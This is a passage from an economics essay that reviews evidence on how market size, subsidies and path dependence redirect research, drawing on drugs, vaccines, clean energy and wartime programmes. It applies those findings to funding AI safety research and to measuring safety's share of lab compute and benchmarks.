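Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, find an elasticity of only 0.23. They use drug sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and count new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient. To separate the effect of the market on research from the reverse effect, they use only the variation in revenue predicted by national income, population and deaths from the relevant diseases.

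At an elasticity of 0.23, one more drug reaches the market for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. This is plausible if a drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop and about half the revenue goes to manufacturing and distribution. The published article, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), reports the same figures. The main weakness is that the data cover 11 years, while a typical drug earns revenue for about 20, so Dubois and colleagues had to estimate the remaining revenue from the average drug in each category.

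Most earlier studies in their review find elasticities of around 0.5. One exception is a 2012 study by Blume-Kohout and Sood of the American government's decision to subsidise prescription drugs for older and disabled people. In that study, a 1 percent larger market led to 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials.

The studies' results differ partly because the studies count different things. A company can start a trial as soon as it has a candidate drug and the money, but many trials fail. If a larger market mainly encourages companies to test weaker candidates, the number of trials rises much faster than the number of successful drugs.

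Competition can also limit how many more drugs a larger market supports. Acemoglu and Linn's model assumes that each better drug takes over its whole market. Dubois and colleagues point out that rival drugs usually share a market and push down each other's prices. In a simple version of their model, the number of drugs rises with the square root of the number of potential customers, so doubling the customers supports only 41 percent more drugs. Discoveries may also become harder as companies use up the easier ideas.

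For safety research, the lower estimates are probably a better guide to how much useful results would increase, and the higher ones to how much activity would increase. A government that pays for safety evaluations could soon have many more of them without a comparable increase in safety.

### What vaccine companies did with a larger market

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three American policies that made developing vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government protected manufacturers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 public health authorities recommended that all infants receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. The policies aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign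 that companies had anticipated them.

Finkelstein compared vaccines for the six affected disease groups with vaccines for up to 26 other diseases. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease, and the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year. The increase began after about a year and lasted until the data end in 1999, which suggests that companies weren't just starting planned trials earlier. New approvals did not increase during the first six years, but after that each affected disease had 0.3 to 0.4 more a year.

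Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on developing vaccines for each additional dollar of expected annual revenue. Finkelstein suggests that the figure may be low partly because companies had few products they could put into trials cheaply and quickly.

The policies had no clear effect on earlier stages of research, which Finkelstein measured by animal trials and patents. This is weak evidence of no effect, because researchers patent little basic vaccine work and the estimates are compatible with an increase in animal trials almost as large as the average number per disease. Still, the clear response came at the last stage of development. If AI is similar, a larger market for safety would quickly produce more testing and refinement of known methods, while exploratory research might need direct funding.

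More research was not always better for society. For several of the diseases, Finkelstein estimates that the new vaccines only took sales from existing ones. But in one case, the benefits of the additional research exceeded the benefits of vaccinating more people with the existing vaccine.

The study can't show whether a temporary policy would have had a lasting effect, because all three policies stayed in force.

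### When the people at risk cannot pay

Medicine offers some evidence of what happens when research has a low private share. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu uses data on 279 diseases in 193 countries from 1990 to 2019 and finds that when the burden of a disease in a country rises by 1 percent, research articles on it rise by only 0.11 to 0.14 percent in the long run. Related work he cites finds that global medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Harm therefore attracts little research when the people it affects have little money.

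Patent rules can have a similar effect. Because patents last for a fixed term, treatments for late-stage cancer are more profitable than prevention or early treatment. Acemoglu describes a 2015 study in which Budish, Roin and Williams found that research strongly favours late-stage treatments.

Acemoglu's comparison of preventive and curative medicine is perhaps the closest measured parallel to AI safety and capabilities research. In a sample of 71 technologies, preventive ones produced about 60 percent more healthy life per dollar. But companies selling curative technologies charged about 170 percent above marginal cost, compared with 46 percent for those selling preventive ones. From this difference in markups, Acemoglu calculates that the socially best ratio of curative to preventive technology is less than half the actual ratio. The estimate depends on classifying each company as either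 curative or preventive, although many sell both kinds of product.

### Energy prices and efficient machines

Energy studies measure how research responds to prices instead of market size. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) uses American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study energy-saving inventions. The technologies include solar energy, fuel cells and heat pumps, as listed in *Fueling the innovative process*. Popp finds that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both led to more patents, measuring knowledge by how often later patents cited earlier ones. The knowledge result supports the productivity effect, because researchers did more where they had better work to build on. But patents differ greatly in value, so more patents need not mean proportionally more energy saved.

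Prices can also change the direction of research without changing its total amount. Acemoglu and Linn describe a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners in the catalogues of Sears, an American retailer. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but only slightly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, its price changed little but its efficiency improved considerably. *Fueling the innovative process* adds that the more efficient models were already technically possible. Manufacturers offered more of them as energy became more expensive.

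Fines for unsafe AI might likewise lead developers to adopt existing safeguards first. That would reduce harm quickly, but it would produce less new safety technology than the change in products suggests.

### Car makers and their past patents

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence on path dependence. It classifies car patents from 80 countries as dirty (combustion engines) or clean (electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars). Companies that face higher fuel prices, including taxes, patent more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tend to continue in the direction of their own past patents and of the research around them.

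Acemoglu reanalyses these data for 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005. In the long run, a 1 percent increase in fuel prices lowers the ratio of dirty to clean technology by 1.2 to 1.9 percent. The 1.2 percent estimate, from ten-year periods, is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

To measure path dependence, Acemoglu estimates δ, the constant in Hémous and Olsen's formula, from how a firm's past patents affect its new ones when its incentives stay the same. If a firm's stock of dirty patents doubles relative to its stock of clean patents, its ratio of new dirty to new clean patents rises by a factor of 2^δ. In the 2012 climate model, δ is one, so that ratio would also double. With Acemoglu's estimate of 0.19, it rises by only 14 percent.

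The table compares cars with two other fields. The automation data cover patents in 66 countries, where an ageing workforce increases demand for machines that replace workers. Each range shows estimates from five-year and ten-year periods.

| | Automation | Medical research | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependence (δ) | 0.23–0.24 | 0–0.07 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Increase in relative new inventions when the relative stock doubles | 17–18% | 0–5% | 10–14% |
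| Elasticity of substitution between workers (σ) | 1.7–1.9 | 1.1 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Elasticity of substitution between products (ε) | 4.1–4.8 | 1.2–1.3 | 6.6–7.3 |

Path dependence is therefore much weaker in these estimates than in the 2012 model, though the method may understate it for cars. Acemoglu compares each firm with its own average over time, using at most four periods per firm. In such short series, this comparison makes a firm's history look less persistent than it is. Some alternative versions of the automation estimates also show stronger path dependence.

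### Do the estimates rule out a tipping point?

Acemoglu's estimates of δσ range from zero to 0.53, all below the value of one that a tipping point requires when workers cannot move between the two technologies.

But the method could not have produced a value above one. Acemoglu does not observe σ directly and calculates it from the long-run response of research to a change in incentives. When the change is in market size and the long-run response is x, the formula can be rearranged as

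σ = (1 + x)/(1 + δx)

If δ is below one, δσ is below one for any positive response. The same is true of the formula for fuel prices. Both formulas assume that the two technologies settle at a stable ratio, which happens only if there is no tipping point. If that assumption is correct, the estimates measure how strongly research responds, but they cannot be used to test the assumption.

A better test would combine the estimate of δ with a separate estimate of how easily one product replaces another. The threshold for a tipping point again depends on how freely workers can move. If δ is 0.19 and workers cannot move, σ must be above about 5.3, far higher than any value in the table. If workers can move freely and machines earn a third of income, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous's condition requires only a product elasticity above about 2.2.

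### How easily one technology replaces another

Acemoglu's estimate of the product elasticity for clean and dirty technology is 6.6 to 7.3, which is between the values of 3 and 10 used in the 2012 climate calibration.

This figure deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it is inferred from patents and not from buyers' choices. The inference requires a value for the share of material inputs in costs, which Acemoglu assumes is 14 percent. If the share were 28 percent and labour's share stayed the same, the same response of patents to fuel prices would imply an elasticity of about 5. The calculation also depends on the assumption of a stable ratio.

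Some technologies behave like complements. Acemoglu describes a study by Moscona and Sastry of American agriculture since the mid-twentieth century, which found that as the climate warmed, research shifted toward the crops most exposed to extreme heat. If the market-size effect had been stronger than the price effect, research would have moved to crops that were still doing well. The study supports the view that a shortage can attract research, as in the case where safety is a component of a useful AI system. But farmers pay for seeds that survive the heat, whereas safeguards that mainly protect outsiders have few natural buyers.

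### The cost of moving researchers

A subsidy can change the direction of research only if people with the right skills take up the work. Nowzohour cites a 2020 study by Deming and Noray, which finds that the skills of science and engineering graduates lose value quickly.

The penalty for newcomers in Nowzohour's model rises with the square of the number who move at once, so moving scientists in several steps carries a smaller total penalty than moving the same number all together. Nowzohour assumes the size of the penalty instead of measuring it, so the model can't show how large it would be in practice.

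Even a modest penalty for switching fields raises the subsidy needed to draw researchers into safety. If newcomers to safety research succeed three quarters as often as they would have in capabilities research, each success must pay a third more to make the move worthwhile. If the penalty fades with experience, a temporary retraining grant could cover much of the cost, even if the field itself needs permanent support.

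Finkelstein notes that the supply of scientists and doctors may respond little to money in the short run. More clinical trials mainly require more funding and more volunteers, both of which the drug industry can usually find. This may help explain why vaccine trials increased within about a year. Where experienced researchers are scarce, a sudden subsidy may mostly raise salaries rather than increase research. The car and automation estimates cover five to ten years, long enough for people to retrain and students to choose a different field, so they probably overstate how much research would shift in a year or two.

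### What would double the amount of safety research?

The drug studies suggest how much the market for safety might have to grow to double the number of useful safety advances. If the number of advances has a constant elasticity e with respect to market size, the market must grow by a factor of 2^(1/e).

| Evidence | Elasticity | Necessary size of the market |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, Dubois and colleagues | 0.23 | 20 times as large |
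| Most earlier drug studies | 0.5 | 4 times as large |
| New drugs and actual spending, Acemoglu and Linn | 1 | Twice as large |
| Early clinical trials, Blume-Kohout and Sood | 2.8 | 1.3 times as large |

The first row extrapolates from much smaller differences in market size, so "20 times" means only that customers' spending alone would probably not be enough. The last row measures the start of research projects, many of which fail.

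A subsidy paid directly to researchers could work better than a larger market. Under Acemoglu's formulas, a permanent subsidy of q, as a proportion of the profits from safety research, multiplies the long-run ratio of safety to capabilities research by

(1 + q)^(σ(1 − δ)/(1 − δσ))

Suppose safety starts with 5 percent of all research, the share Gan assumes for a frontier lab, and the goal is 10 percent. The ratio of safety to capabilities research must then rise by a factor of 2.1. The next table applies each field's estimates to this goal. The last column assumes that research pays equally well in both areas once the subsidy is included.

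| If AI responds like | Permanent subsidy, as a share of profits | Cost, as a share of all research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 93–96% | About 5% |
| Automation | 34–42% | 2.5–3% |
| Cars | 18–25% | 1.5–2% |

In the first row, the government pays for nearly all of the additional safety research. In the last row, the subsidy attracts private money and covers less than half of the increase. These subsidies are much smaller than the multiples of profit in the earlier examples because the aim is to double a small field, not to move every researcher into it.

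The medical figure may be too optimistic. Medical research barely responds to the burden of disease, yet the formula predicts a much stronger response to a subsidy. In the model, the response to disease is weak because a larger market encourages more inventions, which lowers their prices, and a subsidy avoids part of this problem. But if the response is weak because researchers are reluctant to change topics or sick people cannot pay, the prediction could be badly wrong. Acemoglu's three data sets cover responses to ageing, disease and fuel prices, so none of the estimates measures how researchers respond to a subsidy.

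The effect of research funding also depends on how the government awards it. Acemoglu cites a study of US Defense Department research funding in which Howell and colleagues found that conventional contracts for specified work became less effective over time, while open-ended support for new areas led to more successful innovations. He also cites evidence that centrally directed incentives in Chinese universities distorted the choice of research topics. A broad subsidy for AI safety research may therefore achieve more than detailed instructions about which problems to study.

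### Why AI may respond differently

Economists can measure research by drug and car companies by counting approvals and patents. An AI safety method may be a change to a training procedure that a developer never patents or describes in public, which makes the response harder to measure. A patent also lets a drug company charge for its discovery, while a rival can often copy a published safety method for free. The private share could then be lower than in the industries behind these estimates, so the same growth in demand would attract less research.

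Another difference is that only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so one company's decision could change the safety share of the whole field. The car estimates average over thousands of firms, whose individual peculiarities largely cancel out. The leading AI companies also watch each other closely, so a moderate subsidy might have almost no effect if each fears falling behind, or a large effect if one responds and the others follow.

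AI research also depends heavily on compute. A developer can reassign chips between projects much faster than a combustion engineer can learn to design batteries, so AI research could respond faster than car research. But if the chip supply is fixed in the short run, a subsidy for safety compute raises the price of chips for everyone.

Evidence from fuel prices may be a poor guide to the effects of a tax on compute or electricity. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a developer who chooses how capable an AI system to build. If the market value of greater capability grows at least as fast as the energy it requires, the developer aims for the frontier even when electricity is expensive. If energy needs grow faster than value, higher energy costs limit the developer more. Competition can also make developers more sensitive to these costs by reducing their profit margins, unless demand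 is so strong that margins stay high. A tax that would redirect a car maker's research could therefore have little effect on an AI developer in a booming market.

The six-year wait for additional vaccine approvals is especially important because AI is advancing so fast. AI developers need no such approval for most safety methods and can test many of them quickly. Even so, a new subsidy might lead to more safety experiments within a year but few reliable safeguards before the next generation of models arrives.

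## Historical cases of temporary pushes on research

In a few historical cases, a government or a large buyer pushed research in one direction and later withdrew. These cases offer some evidence on whether research returns to its old direction once support ends. However, few of them have a good comparison, and in several another buyer took over before the first one left.

### Wartime research contracts

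In 1941 the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to work on radar, weapons and medicines for the war. OSRD contracted the research out to universities and companies, and ended its work soon after the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses patents from before and after the war to compare places and technologies that received a lot of OSRD work with those that received little. Places with more wartime research in a field kept patenting more in that field until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the fields that OSRD had funded.

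This is the strongest evidence that a push of a few years can affect research for decades. The evidence is strong partly because Gross and Sampat used data on all OSRD-funded inventions, not just the famous ones. They attribute the effect mainly to clustering, in which researchers and companies settle near others who do similar work, and each newcomer makes the place more attractive to the next.

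However, government money soon returned. American military spending rose sharply from 1950, giving electronics companies that had grown on wartime contracts a large new customer. The study therefore shows that a temporary programme can have lasting effects in a country that keeps buying similar technology, but it is weaker evidence about a field that loses its main customer.

### A reactor designed for submarines

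Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy chose this design for its nuclear submarines. Gans recounts that private companies then built on this work to develop civilian power stations, even though heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. Light-water reactors improved while other designs fell behind.

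Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water reactors to dynamic increasing returns, a form of path dependence in which each new user makes a technology more attractive, even if it is inferior. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Light water reactors came to dominate the market instead, and they also account for most of the reactors under construction in the magazine's survey.

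The only real comparison is Canada, which developed heavy-water reactors and still uses them, so this alternative to light water was at least workable. But nobody knows how well the rival designs would have performed with as much investment as light water received, and the judgment that light water is inferior rests partly on designs that engineers never developed as far.

Critics of light-water reactors worry that the fuel can melt if the cooling water fails, even after the reactor has shut down. This happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. Gans notes that safety concerns then halted new construction. By then, a company that wanted to build a different type of reactor would have started decades behind.

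A tipping point therefore locks in whatever technology a push happened to favour, along with that technology's faults. The Navy needed a compact reactor, but compactness matters much less in a power station. An early subsidy or standard for AI safety could have a similar effect if it favoured a method that suited the first large buyer, because developers might keep improving that method even after a better one appeared.

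### Solar panels after the German subsidies

From 2000, Germany guaranteed solar power producers a high price for their electricity, usually for 20 years. Installations boomed, and Germany reduced the guaranteed price for new ones. Spain and Italy also cut their subsidies, and Spain's cuts applied even to existing installations. New German installations fell by about four fifths between 2012 and 2015. But by then China was supporting both solar factories and solar farms. When China abruptly cut its own subsidies in 2018, its annual installations fell for two years, then passed their old record in 2021.

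The market survived these cuts because panels had become so cheap. By 2020 they cost roughly a tenth of what they had in 2010. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, cite an estimate that public and private research accounts for about 60 percent of the worldwide fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. For example, manufacturers learned to use larger silicon crystals and cut them into thinner slices. Experience and larger factories also lowered costs.

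Support does not always make a technology cheap. Solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to concentrate sunlight and produce heat, were cheaper than solar panels in 2010, but by 2017 panels cost about a third as much. Manufacturers get many chances to improve panels because they are small, identical units that a factory can make by the million, while a solar thermal plant is a large construction project.

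No single subsidy lasted long enough to turn solar power from an expensive niche product into a competitive one. German customers paid for the early growth, and Chinese support funded much of the later growth. Without that support, the German programme might now look like a failure.

### The fall in clean energy patents

Research on clean energy shrank while solar panels were spreading. Acemoglu and colleagues find that renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 patents on renewable energy, nuclear power and biofuels in 2009, and 860 in 2016. Clean patents also fell relative to fossil-fuel patents in Canada, France and Germany.

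Climate Home News' *Cleantech patent applications plummet, sparking fears for innovation* reports an even steeper fall. Applications for climate-related inventions in power generation dropped from 1,256 in 2011 to 285 in 2018, while inventions in health and communication grew steadily. The last part of that fall may be exaggerated, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing and databases take even longer to become complete. Acemoglu and colleagues end their data in 2016 for this reason.

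The decline also looks smaller from an earlier starting point. Among inventions whose owners sought patents in at least two countries, solar panel patents were 53 percent higher in 2015 than in 2006 and wind patents were 62 percent higher, while patents of all kinds had grown by 16 percent. Clean energy still had a larger share of invention than before the boom, although it had lost much of what it gained during the boom.

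Some of the fall reflects success, since a mature technology leaves less to invent. According to *The State of Energy Innovation 2026*, the International Energy Agency's annual review of energy research, patenting of ordinary silicon panels has declined since 2010, while patenting of perovskite, a newer material, has grown to more than 70 percent of all solar cell patents. Patenting has also shifted toward batteries. Energy storage, which Acemoglu and colleagues leave out of their count, made up 40 percent of energy patents in 2023.

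The push on solar power therefore had a lasting effect if the goal was a cheap product, but was partly reversed if the goal was continuing research. For AI safety, this difference matters most if each new generation of systems needs new safeguards, because a cheap and widely used safeguard would not then make up for losing the people who could invent the next one.

### How much of the fall was due to shale gas?

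Acemoglu and colleagues give the shale gas boom a central role. New drilling methods raised American gas production by half between 2007 and 2018, and the average cost of gas as a fuel fell from 2.8 times that of coal in 2006–2010 to 1.4 times in 2011–2015.

To test the explanation, they compare gas prices and patents in 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. When gas becomes 1 percent cheaper in a country, the ratio of clean to fossil-fuel patents by its inventors is about 0.25 percent lower two years later. By this estimate, halving the gas price, which is how far it fell relative to coal, would lower the ratio by about 16 percent. The actual American ratio fell by about 31 percent, from 1.47 to 1.02, so gas prices would explain roughly half of the decline. The share may be larger, because the comparison between countries leaves out inventors' response to changes in world gas prices.

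In their simulation of the American electricity sector, gas accounts for nearly the whole decline. The simulation predicts a fall from 1.52 to 1.08, although they did not adjust the model to match these figures. But it omits other shocks of the period, so the close match doesn't show that those shocks were unimportant.

The fall in solar and wind patents has several possible causes. European governments cut their solar subsidies, and the price of a European permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide fell from about €30 to below €10 after the financial crisis. Hopes for a national climate law in the United States faded in 2010. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that inventors may also have used up the easier ideas. They doubt that competition from Chinese solar factories was the main cause in the United States, because wind patents fell too. They find no similar reversal in public research spending.

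France and Germany are harder to explain, since neither produces shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European inventors sell their products worldwide and that Europe was also receiving more Russian gas. This is reasonable, but the subsidy cuts fit the European timing at least as well. Clean research probably suffered from both cheaper gas and smaller subsidies.

### When a rival technology improves

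The same simulation shows how an improvement in a rival technology can undo a push that would otherwise have succeeded. Under the American policies of 2006–2020, research would have moved steadily toward clean energy, but the gas boom shifts it toward fossil fuels, where it stays. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a fossil-fuel trap. The boom starts to raise emissions in about 2023, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher than they would have been without it.

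The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave large tax credits to clean energy. In the simulation, the act raises the clean electricity subsidy from about 3 to 20 percent. If the act is permanent, the economy escapes the trap, but clean research remains weaker for decades than it would have been without the boom.

The best policy does more, subsidising clean research at about 70 percent even without the boom and adding another 25 percentage points in the boom's early decades. The boom hardly changes the best carbon tax. How large a research subsidy needs to be thus depends on what happens to the competing technology after the programme starts. A government that set a fixed subsidy for a safer kind of AI would face the same difficulty if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train the riskier kind.

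### Research in an emergency

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, public spending on energy research in IEA member countries reached about 0.1 percent of GDP. It is now about half that share. Clean energy's share of patents also fell when energy became cheaper in the mid-1980s.

During the first energy crisis, governments mainly paid for research. By the 2000s, many also guaranteed a price for clean electricity or required companies to buy it. Technologies such as wind power and energy storage then reached a share of patents three to five times as high as during the first crisis. Higher energy prices contributed to both peaks, so guaranteed demand can't account for all of the difference.

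The earlier research was still useful, but its benefits took a long time to arrive. According to the IEA, governments funded work on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and British public money paid for the first patent in 1981. Later policies created markets in which companies could improve the batteries. Governments also paid for almost all the early work on newer kinds of geothermal power from the 1970s to the 2010s, and large private investments are only now following. Knowledge can survive a drop in funding, but a wait of several decades would be far too long for AI.

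Pandemic research has followed a similar course. In 2020 governments paid companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines and promised to buy the doses. Demand then collapsed, and Pfizer's sales of its vaccine fell from about $38 billion in 2022 to about $5 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Companies still use the technology to work on flu and cancer, so the field has kept some of its people and equipment.

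It is hard to say how much research the emergency funding permanently added, because most rich countries increased and reduced their spending at about the same time. But earlier outbreaks show that knowledge can outlast public attention. Researchers who studied MERS, a related virus that appeared in 2012, found a way to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and vaccine developers used the method in 2020.

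### The American cutback of 2025

In July 2025 Congress voted to end the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for wind and solar power years early. In the simulation, escaping the fossil-fuel trap depends on permanent support, which the vote removed. This does not necessarily mean that the United States is back in the trap, because Acemoglu and colleagues simulate only a permanent act and no act, and they do not model how Chinese production has lowered the cost of batteries and solar panels worldwide.

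The first investment figures show a slowdown rather than a collapse. The IEA reports that the US federal budget for energy research fell by 8 percent in 2025, and that the government paused or cancelled some planned spending. Some researchers ran short of money or turned to other markets. The agency also lowered its forecast for global renewable energy in 2030 by 5 percent because of policy and regulatory changes.

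Venture capital for energy companies fell for the third year in a row, to $27 billion. The decline began well before the cutback, and the total would have been nearly flat without the drop in funding for electric transport. American start-ups even increased their share of the world total to almost half. Investors were also moving to AI, which received nearly 30 percent of all venture capital in 2025.

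Patent data can't yet show the effect of the cutback, because the IEA's complete figures end in 2023. That year, Chinese inventors filed twice as many international energy patents as inventors in the United States, Japan or Europe, and twice as many as they had filed in 2020. If this growth continues, worldwide research may remain steady even as American research declines. German solar subsidies ended similarly, with another country taking over the market.

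### What separates the lasting cases from the others

The table compares the main cases on four conditions that could explain why some pushes lasted.

| Case | Paying customers after support fell | Costs fell with use | People and institutions stayed | Rival technology improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime research fields | Yes, above all the military | In electronics | Yes, in local clusters | No single rival |
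| Light-water reactors | Yes, power companies | Disputed | Yes | Rivals fell behind |
| Solar panels | Yes, mostly in other countries | Yes, greatly | Production moved to China | Yes, natural gas |
| Clean energy research after 2010 | Fewer than inventors had expected | Yes, for wind and solar | Only in part | Yes, natural gas |
| Energy research after the oil shocks | Few | Slowly | Only in part | Yes, oil became cheap |
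| Covid-19 vaccines | Far fewer | Not the main obstacle | Partly, in other uses of the method | No |

A paying customer was present in every case that lasted. The customer does not need to value the technology for its own sake, because a rule can create the demand. Gans gives the examples of leaded petrol and of freon, a cooling gas that damages the ozone layer. Governments required companies to switch to alternatives that were more expensive at the time, and the rules encouraged research on those alternatives before anyone adopted them. These rules never expired. They are the closest parallel to AI safeguards that protect outsiders, since few drivers would have paid extra to spare strangers from lead. (The gases that replaced freon turned out to warm the climate, so a second round of rules had to follow.)

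Falling costs help because the next buyer has to provide less support. A safeguard might become cheaper if developers used it in every model and learned from each one. But a safety evaluation that takes experts as long the tenth time as the first would depend on outside money for as long as anyone wanted it done.

Clean energy may have lost researchers easily because so many of them were new to the field. About a third of clean energy patents came from people patenting for the first time, and about a fifth from people who had previously worked outside energy, for example on semiconductors. Only about 4 percent came from inventors who had switched from fossil fuels. Newcomers with widely useful skills can easily move to other fields. Safety researchers are in a similar position, because most of them could earn a good living in capabilities research, and AI labs have sometimes let their own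 safety commitments lapse. The wartime programme, by contrast, left behind companies and university departments that gave people a reason to stay.

Progress in a rival technology is the least favourable condition for AI safety. Gas became cheaper only after the push for clean energy was well under way, whereas capabilities research is already advancing rapidly and attracts far more money than safety research. Such progress matters most when a safer kind of AI has to compete with riskier systems, but it can increase demand for safety when safety is part of a useful product.

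Six cases are too few to determine how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. A large market, for instance, both lowers costs and keeps people employed. The cases support the weaker claim that the effects of a push are unlikely to last if it ends before anyone else is willing to pay.

### The pushes that nobody remembers

Historians study light-water reactors because they became the dominant reactor design, and solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are famous because they also succeeded. Programmes that produced nothing usually leave little to study, so a list of well-known cases makes temporary support look more effective than it is.

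Judging by the IEA's figures, this bias can be large. The most complete evaluations followed several American energy programmes over decades and found benefits at least three times as large as the costs. Some examples, such as research on wind power and efficient buildings, returned several hundred dollars for every dollar spent. Someone who knew only those examples could overestimate the typical return about a hundredfold. Even the most complete evaluations cover only programmes that somebody chose to evaluate, and they measure whether the research was worth its cost, not whether it continued after the funding ended.

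In 1982 Japan began a ten-year national AI programme to build "fifth generation" computers, with special hardware for logical reasoning. The machines worked, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy the specialised ones, and the approach never won a large market. The programme trained many researchers but did not redirect the computer industry.

To find out how often temporary pushes have lasting effects, someone would have to list research programmes when they began and follow all of them, including the failures. Gross and Sampat come close to this within a single wartime agency. No comparable list exists for research programmes in general, so the share with lasting effects is unknown, and it is probably lower than the famous cases suggest.

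## What is observed in AI research itself

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that a frontier lab starts with 5 percent of its compute in safety research. AI companies have begun to publish figures that can be used to check such assumptions. Most cover a single company or a short period, so they give only a rough idea of how large safety research is and who pays for it.

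### How much research goes to safety

The most direct estimate of safety's share of AI research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal for what AI companies should tell the public. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI used about 12 percent.

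The estimate covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. It is also a share of research compute, whereas Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute. If research takes 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total is about 4.4 percent, close to Gan's assumption. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so safety compute would have cost roughly $240 million that quarter.

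Staff are harder to count because many people do both kinds of research. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" worked on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a trained model's outputs until it behaves as its developer wants. The same teams make the model follow instructions and answer questions well, which is much of what customers pay for. Including these teams in the count makes safety look like a substantial part of the industry rather than a much smaller field.

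Arb Research defines safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. This definition excludes work on misuse, security and policy. A company that counts its safeguards against bioweapons as safety work would therefore count a larger share of its staff as working on safety than Arb Research would.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI research papers concerned safety. A newer analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, uses an AI model to classify the publications of three leading labs from their titles. It covers 86 blog posts from Anthropic since 2021, 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023 and only 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so reclassifying one post would change its safety share for a typical year by about 17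 percentage points. Companies also choose what to publish, so a lab that publishes its safety research but keeps its capabilities research secret will seem to do mostly safety research.

The estimate of 2 percent is a share of papers across a whole academic field, while the estimate of 6 percent is a share of research compute at a single company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so they do not contradict each other. Neither shows how much safety research OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers do.

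### Where the rest of the compute goes

Using the registration statement that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, Gan calculates that at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. In the later period, at least 73 percent therefore went to other uses, including research and model development, free users, and Anthropic's own use of its models. The share for research could be lower than 73 percent.

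Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reached a similar result for 2025 from press reports. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of about 60 to 40. Gan also cites estimates that research made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If research's share of a company's compute spending can change by about 25 percentage points in one year, a rule designed around today's split could soon be out of date.

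The registration statement also mentions that demand for compute has exceeded Anthropic's supply. Gan infers that the company could have sold more to customers but kept the compute for research. If so, a chip used for research is worth more to Anthropic than the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of its rivals. The clean energy model measures the reward for research by the profits of a single period, but AI developers seem to be investing for a much larger future market. A subsidy that made safety research as profitable as capabilities research at today's sales would therefore probably be too small.

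### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A subsidy for safety also requires a way to recognise progress in it. AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks do not.

Researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They combined the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighting the tests so that the scores differed as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, and zero means that they are unrelated.

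For comparison, capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 percent as low. They found high correlations for two common tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences.

| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which AI models grade conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
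| Chatbot Arena, in which users choose the better of two answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |

A developer could therefore improve its results on either benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call presenting such an improvement as progress in safety "safetywashing". They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks report this correlation.

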